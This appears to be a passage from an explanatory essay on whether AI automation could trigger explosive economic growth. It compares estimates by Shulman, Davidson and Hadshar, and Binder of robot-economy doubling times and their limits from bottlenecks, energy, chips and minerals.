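| Tasks automated | Sum | Does growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in all four areas | 1.00 | Only above this share |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | No, it just reaches the line |
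| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | Only above this share |
| All production, nothing else | 1.00 | No, it just reaches the line |
| All other research, nothing else | 0.54 | No |
| All software research, 5% in the other areas | 1.33 | Yes |

The last row matches the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate. When calibrated to trends in AI progress, their model produces a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads to infinity in a finite time. The hand calculation also implies that growth would accelerate. The result depends heavily on chips, because automating 5 percent of chip research contributes 0.25 of the 0.33 above the line, while automating 5 percent of production contributes only 0.05.

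The threshold depends on β. If software gets only 30 percent harder with each doubling, as Shulman guessed, the threshold for equal automation falls from 13 percent to about 11. If chip research gets harder twice as fast as assumed, with a β of 0.4, the threshold rises to about 20 percent. With Davidson's most pessimistic 2025 estimate for software, a β of 2.5, the sum in the last row falls to 0.73, and growth doesn't keep accelerating even with all software research automated.

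Fully automating production reaches the line for explosive growth in the 2026 sense but does not cross it. The resulting steady growth could still exceed Davidson's 2021 threshold of 30 percent. A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek, revised in 2025, finds that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. Korinek also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two are not independent.

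The condition does not determine how quickly growth would accelerate. If the sum is barely above 1, the acceleration could be too slow to notice for a long time, and the six-year figure depends on the simulation's further assumptions. The condition also assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. Under this assumption, if AI does a tenth of the tasks in production, each doubling of AI labour directly adds about 7 percent to the combined output of all tasks, no matter how much AI labour there already is.

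### Weak links

Many economists expect tasks to behave more like links in a chain, where the weakest one limits the whole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models AI's effect on research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. For example, even if AI could design a cancer drug in minutes, the drug would still have to go through clinical trials. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. In their account, the tasks that people still perform limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others.

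In the simplified task model from the research loop, with ρ at −0.5, output can reach at most 1/h³ times its original level, where h is the share of tasks left to people. Further growth therefore requires further automation. For this ceiling to rise by 30 percent a year, h must fall by about 8 percent a year, which halves it every eight years. If h takes 50 years to halve, the ceiling rises by only about 4 percent a year.

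Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation. The steep rise in AI's share of the work at Anthropic is evidence that AI research will be automated quickly. It is much weaker evidence about construction or medicine, where AI companies don't control the work and can't run it on a computer.

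Shulman discussed the same objection with 80,000 Hours, where it was called Baumol effects. As some goods become cheap, spending shifts to those that are still hard to produce. He replied that many of the proposed bottlenecks, such as management and marketing, are jobs people can learn, so AI that can learn any human job could do them too. Other bottlenecks begin as a tiny part of the economy. He argued that if one sector grew from 1 percent of spending to 99 percent because everything else had become a thousand times more plentiful, people would already be at least a hundred times richer.

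The bottleneck formula supports him if substitution is only moderately hard. With ρ at −0.5, a fixed input with a weight of 1 percent would let output grow at most 10,000-fold, compared with fourfold for a weight of 50 percent. If substitution is harder, even an input with a small weight can severely limit growth. With ρ at −2, output could grow only tenfold with the same 1 percent weight.

Shulman thinks waiting time is the most likely input of this kind. A factory might need a crystal that takes days to grow, and some experiments can't be sped up. He expects that using simulations and running many experiments at once will avoid most of these delays. He told Wiblin that he had not found a good candidate for a process that would prevent fast growth, and invited people to suggest one.

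## Robots that build robots

Shulman told Patel that many people can imagine AI becoming very capable on servers but have trouble seeing how that would change industry. His account starts with human workers, because robots are scarce. In 2023 manufacturers made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, and hands were among the most expensive parts. People have billions of hands, and even in a factory they spend most of their working time looking at things and deciding what to do. AI could do both, and guide each worker through a phone and headset.

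Average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned more than $100,000. Leaving aside the time needed to build tools for everyone, Shulman suggested that AI coaching could make a typical worker five or ten times as productive. He also guessed that hand movements make up about 10 percent of the work in a rich country, so moving office workers into manual jobs could increase manual labour about tenfold.

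These workers could convert car factories to make robots, much as American industry converted to military production in the Second World War. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and Shulman calculated that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, that allows 90 kilograms per robot, which is a plausible weight. But the industry's revenue was about $2 trillion, or $2,000 per robot, while the better industrial robots cost $50,000. At that price, a billion robots would cost $50 trillion, about half of world output. Shulman described cars as only "somewhat" cheaper per kilogram than high-end robots, but these figures imply a 25-fold difference. Converting the factories would not be enough unless robots also became far cheaper.

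Shulman then asked how quickly a robot could repay its cost. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and never stopped could do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in months. Patel pointed out that this was a financial payback time, and Shulman agreed that it would diverge from the physical one, which is the time robots and factories need to produce their own equivalent.

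The need to build new factories slows physical doubling. A manufacturer that uses a factory for ten years can spread its cost over ten years of output. To double everything in one year, it would have to build a new factory for that year's production, which raises the factory cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman thinks savings of tenfold or more from larger scale, better design and no longer paying people to think could offset this. With those savings, a robot that costs $50,000 now might cost $5,000 if factory costs were still spread over ten years, and the extra factories would bring it back to around $50,000. This is how he arrived at a doubling time of less than a year, later falling to months.

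### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar expect less from AI-directed workers. They estimate that AI could make manual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, mostly by bringing the average closer to today's best. Office workers taking manual jobs could double the manual workforce. The three factors multiply to 12, which they round to ten. In the forum version, they suggest this could happen within a few years. Even their estimate assumes the new workers have machines to use. With a labour share of 0.6, as in the growth formula used earlier, doubling the workers without adding machines raises output by only about half.

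The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast it could double once robots do all the physical work. They hold physical technology at today's level and compare the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials it bought. (The paper misprints both figures as billions.) If all of that added value became new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make the process two to four times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it.

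Their other estimate, to which they give less weight, starts from a single robot. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They then lengthen the estimate, partly for Shulman's reason that the robots would need new factories, whose cost could no longer be spread over ten years. Building quickly also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require new factories within weeks instead of the one or two years they now take. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking, which they suppose is half the cost of a robot, brings it back to a year or less.

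The paper's main text gives the initial doubling time as "on the order of a year", but one passage in an appendix gives "a few years". The reasons just before that passage all support a shorter doubling time, so the longer figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Still, the paper is a rough research note, and a few years is within the error one should expect from these methods.

A simple formula puts Shulman's figures and theirs on the same footing. Suppose a robot's whole cost, C, pays for factories and equipment that last ten years, and the robot does work worth V a year. If everything must double in T years, the cost rises to 10C/T. The robot earns V × T in that time, so the two are equal when

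T = √(10C/V)

The table takes Shulman's "few hundred thousand" dollars to mean $300,000.

| Assumptions | Cost today | Work per year | Simple payback | Doubling time with new factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, full cost | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 2.0 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, half the cost removed | $50,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 months | 1.4 years |
| Shulman, no savings | $50,000 | $300,000 | 2 months | 1.3 years |
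| Shulman, tenfold savings | $5,000 | $300,000 | 6 days | 5 months |

Without Shulman's tenfold savings, his figures give nearly the same doubling time as theirs. So the disagreement about the first doubling is mostly about when the savings begin. Shulman includes them from the start because he expects very capable AI to have redesigned the robots and factories by then.

All four rows have the same weakness as the payback times for chips, because they value the work at a human wage that would not last. The comparison based on factories avoids this problem but leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on.

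### A check against industrial data

Binder includes these other industries using government tables that record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. More robots require more steel, which requires more ore, electricity and steelworks, and each of those needs inputs of its own. Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest while supplying all of one another's needs. Binder's doubling time of about a year is for that mix, with 2017 production methods and everything reinvested.

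Binder's result supports Davidson and Hadshar's estimate but is not quite independent of it. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting that they compare the value of capital with its output. Binder's result is best read as a more thorough version of the same estimate.

It also suggests that the price of a robot, to which Shulman devoted much of his argument, is not the main constraint. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour around the clock would repay its cost in six weeks. The economy still takes a year to double because most of what it has to reproduce is other machinery and buildings. He writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would make little difference, but in his technical calculations it raises the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years if factories keep their present hours.

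People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder finds that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half, and his technical write-up gives a doubling time of about two years for moderate savings rates.

Production methods designed for robots would be faster. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable, since if a machine were built to last 30 years, the economy would be far larger for nearly all of that time than when the machine was built. Some methods from as early as 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less machinery. With such changes, Binder's central estimate falls to between four and eight months, a range that includes the five months from Shulman's figures. Binder reaches this estimate using only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

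These doubling times apply to an economy already built for growth, with far more heavy industry than today's. Binder estimates that the transition to such an economy would take several years. Machine tools are in short supply at the start, and electricity generation is already so large that doubling it takes about four years, though the next doubling takes only two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Shulman told Patel that robots could be out-producing human hands and feet in less than a year. On Binder's figures, that looks much too fast unless AI has first transformed manufacturing technology.

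A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. This criticism is fair and applies to all these estimates, because they assume complete automation and give no probability that it will happen or that governments will allow what follows.

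### How much faster the doublings could become

With fixed technology, the robot stock would keep doubling at the same pace. If robots became twice as easy to make, the stock would grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon that might happen using experience curves, which relate an industry's costs to its cumulative production. Across the whole economy, cumulative production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. Chemicals have needed one to ten doublings, and computer chips, a famous exception, only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one for robots but doesn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings of the robot stock before its growth rate doubles.

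The next table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes a year and improvement is smooth.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the stock to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 | 10 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 years |

Experience curves are an uncertain guide here because costs fell partly through research done while production grew, and the curves don't separate the effect of that research from the effect of producing more. AI could do the research faster, but if the stock of robots doubles every few months, there is also less time to test each new design.

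The comparison with fruit flies suggests how fast reproduction could physically be. Shulman told Patel that a fly can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. Two hundred in three weeks would multiply the population by a hundred each generation, doubling it about every three days. Some bacteria divide in 20 minutes, but they need food that something else has produced. Davidson and Hadshar prefer flies because they have brains and so might be able to follow complex instructions. They also give a more cautious comparison with rats, which can double in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but neither animal makes steel or computer chips, so it is unclear whether anything that quick could also rebuild an industrial economy.

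Shulman said he would rather not rely on molecular machines, because people dispute whether they would work and he could reach much the same conclusions with ordinary robots. Davidson and Hadshar include nanotechnology as the third stage of their industrial explosion, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. They treat doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on its speed.

Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher William MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast released on 22 January 2026. The episode's list of topics includes "the case for weekly doubling times" and why the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. The list doesn't indicate how likely Davidson thinks weekly doubling is, or when it might begin. One reason for the contrast with software, which follows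 from the arithmetic above, is that robots that build robots can keep doubling at a steady pace with no new ideas, so any improvement in technology shortens the doubling time. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips depends entirely on new ideas, so it can fizzle out.

To get from yearly to weekly doubling, the growth rate has to double 5.7 times. If each of those takes three doublings of the stock, the stock has to double 17 times, which is more than 100,000-fold growth. Davidson and Hadshar argue that there is room for this much growth. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. In their middle case, doubling times would fall to a few hours before the robots reached that limit. In their most aggressive case, doubling times would fall below one second, which shows how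 unreliable the curves become when extrapolated this far.

Counting from the few humanoid robots that exist today also overstates the room for growth, because the robots would need mines, factories and power stations, and the world already has many of these. World energy use is about 18 terawatts, and 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10,000 terawatts. If energy use grows in step with output, output could double about nine times before reaching that limit. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves every three doublings, it would fall to about six weeks. Weekly doubling would require the doubling time to halve every 1.6 doublings, which is near the fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, or large improvements from research instead of production experience.

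### Power, chips, minerals and demand

Solar panels set a firmer limit on the doubling time. A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate the energy needed to build another like it. Even if all the energy goes into expansion, the system's doubling time is at least 0.69 times its payback time. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year, so they could not double in less than about eight months. Weekly doubling would require a payback time of ten days or less.

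In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder asks how short the energy payback time could get. With present technology, an electrified solar-powered economy could double about every 17 months, compared with about seven months for one using fossil fuels. Manufacturers build today's panels to survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder's design uses much thinner panels that need to last only one year. Even with storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he includes the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the panels, along with construction and transport delays, the doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

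Nobody has built such a system, and it depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. Even so, the result makes it look physically plausible for energy to double in a matter of weeks, though doubling every week is slightly faster than the result supports. Binder sets aside atomically precise manufacturing, the last of the three phases listed for Davidson's conversation with MacAskill. He also warns that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than power systems and may be slower to multiply.

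Chips are the hardest of these to judge because chip factories take years to build, even though Binder's tables imply that computing equipment recoups the cost of everything used to make it in about ten days. If the economy doubles every year, a factory that takes two years to build has to be designed for four times the demand that exists when construction starts. Investors could do this if chip factories remain a small part of total investment, but not if the few suppliers of specialized equipment, such as the lithography company ASML, cannot expand that quickly. An average over about 400 industries could hide this kind of shortage.

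Minerals matter less in the early doublings. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much higher extraction costs would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. His solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings of today's energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts, after about six doublings.

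Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, because everyone displaced from the other 19 could move to that one. That is more than four doublings, but it is only possible if the displaced workers can learn the remaining task.

It is less obvious who would want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is enough demand for the first three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on what the owners of the machines wanted, and he expects rivalry between countries to keep investment going. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, including four times as many weapons.
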